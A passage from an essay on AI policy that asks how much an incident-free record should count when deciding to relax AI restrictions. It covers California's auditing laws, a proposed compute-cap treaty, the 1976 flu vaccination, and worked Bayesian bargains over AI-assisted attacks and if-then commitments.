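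The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the group's argument that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. This is a good argument for waiting, because companies may spend years complying with rules that other governments then contradict. But it would be just as good if an attack had already happened, so the absence of one doesn't strengthen it. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

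### When to lift a limit

A government that has restricted AI has to decide when to relax the restrictions and how much weight to give a record without incidents. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) considers a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. It treats a lack of AI-related incidents under the cap as only "weak evidence" for raising the cap.

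The most important reason is that raising the cap would allow stronger models that nobody had used during the quiet period. The record would mostly be about models about as powerful as today's, since those would probably stay in use under the treaty. Finke also worries that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. Companies that wanted to lift it would have an incentive to keep incidents quiet. It may also be unclear whether to blame an incident on the AI system or on its user, owner or manufacturer.

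The treaty would also need a threshold of harm. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. If the cap could rise only after a year with no incidents at all, it might never rise. Finke rates the absence of incidents as easy to verify, which seems generous given how hard it can be to decide who or what was responsible. Finke considers progress in safety research and in society's defences a more accurate test, though harder to verify.

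A sceptic could object that such a treaty can only get stricter, since incidents count against lifting the cap but their absence is barely a reason to lift it. Finke's recommendation partly answers this by limiting the agreement to five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

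### Agreeing on the test beforehand

While American officials were planning the 1976 vaccinations, the public-health professor Russell Alexander asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of giving it. They never settled on an answer. The southern hemisphere then went through its winter flu season without an outbreak of the new strain. Pandemic flu spreads fast and doctors were looking for it, so the lack of an outbreak was strong evidence that the risk was low, but the vaccinations began in October anyway.

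*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments act on the best available evidence, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise their controls. That is sensible, but unless officials say beforehand what would make them revise a control, they can always find a reason to keep or scrap it.

Suppose two officials disagree at the end of 2026 about how often AI-assisted attacks on the scale of NotPetya will happen. The worried official expects one every two years, and the sceptical official expects one every twenty. They agree to count attacks from January 2027 to December 2029 and name an agency to decide whether AI did a substantial part of the work, which should help them avoid the trouble Rees and Pinker had over the origin of Covid. Over those three years, the worried official expects 1.5 attacks on average and the sceptical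 official expects 0.15.

| Attacks by the end of 2029 | Chance on the worried view | Chance on the sceptical view | Probability of the worried view, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% | 21% |
| One | 33% | 13% | 72% |
| Two or more | 44% | 1% | 98% |

They can then agree in advance what to do after each result. Suppose a measure has a break-even rate of 0.2 attacks a year. With even odds on the two views, the expected rate is 0.275, so the measure is worth adopting now. Three years without an attack would lower the expected rate to about 0.14, and the worried official promises to let the measure lapse if that happens. A single attack would raise the expected rate to about 0.37, and the sceptical official promises to keep the measure if that happens.

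This bargain ignores the measure's own effect. If the measure stops half of all attacks, the worried view implies only 0.75 attacks over the three years, so a clean record is less surprising under that view. The probability of the worried view then falls only to 34%, and the expected rate without the measure is about 0.20, almost exactly the break-even rate. The officials therefore need to write down how many attacks they expect with the measure in place, or they might mistake its success for evidence that the risk is low and repeal it.

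A bargain based on the number of biological attacks would take decades to settle anything, so the two sides would do better to base it on experimental results. A sceptic could promise to support stricter rules if a large trial found that a current model tripled novices' success in the laboratory. A worried person could promise to accept looser rules if several such trials, including some with trained biologists, found no benefit.

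Some AI companies already make promises of this general kind, which Bengio and colleagues call "if-then commitments". A company says in advance which safeguards it will add if a model reaches a certain level of ability. People who disagree about when a model will become dangerous can still agree on what should happen if one does. But the companies write these commitments themselves, and Bengio and colleagues say there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases the model.
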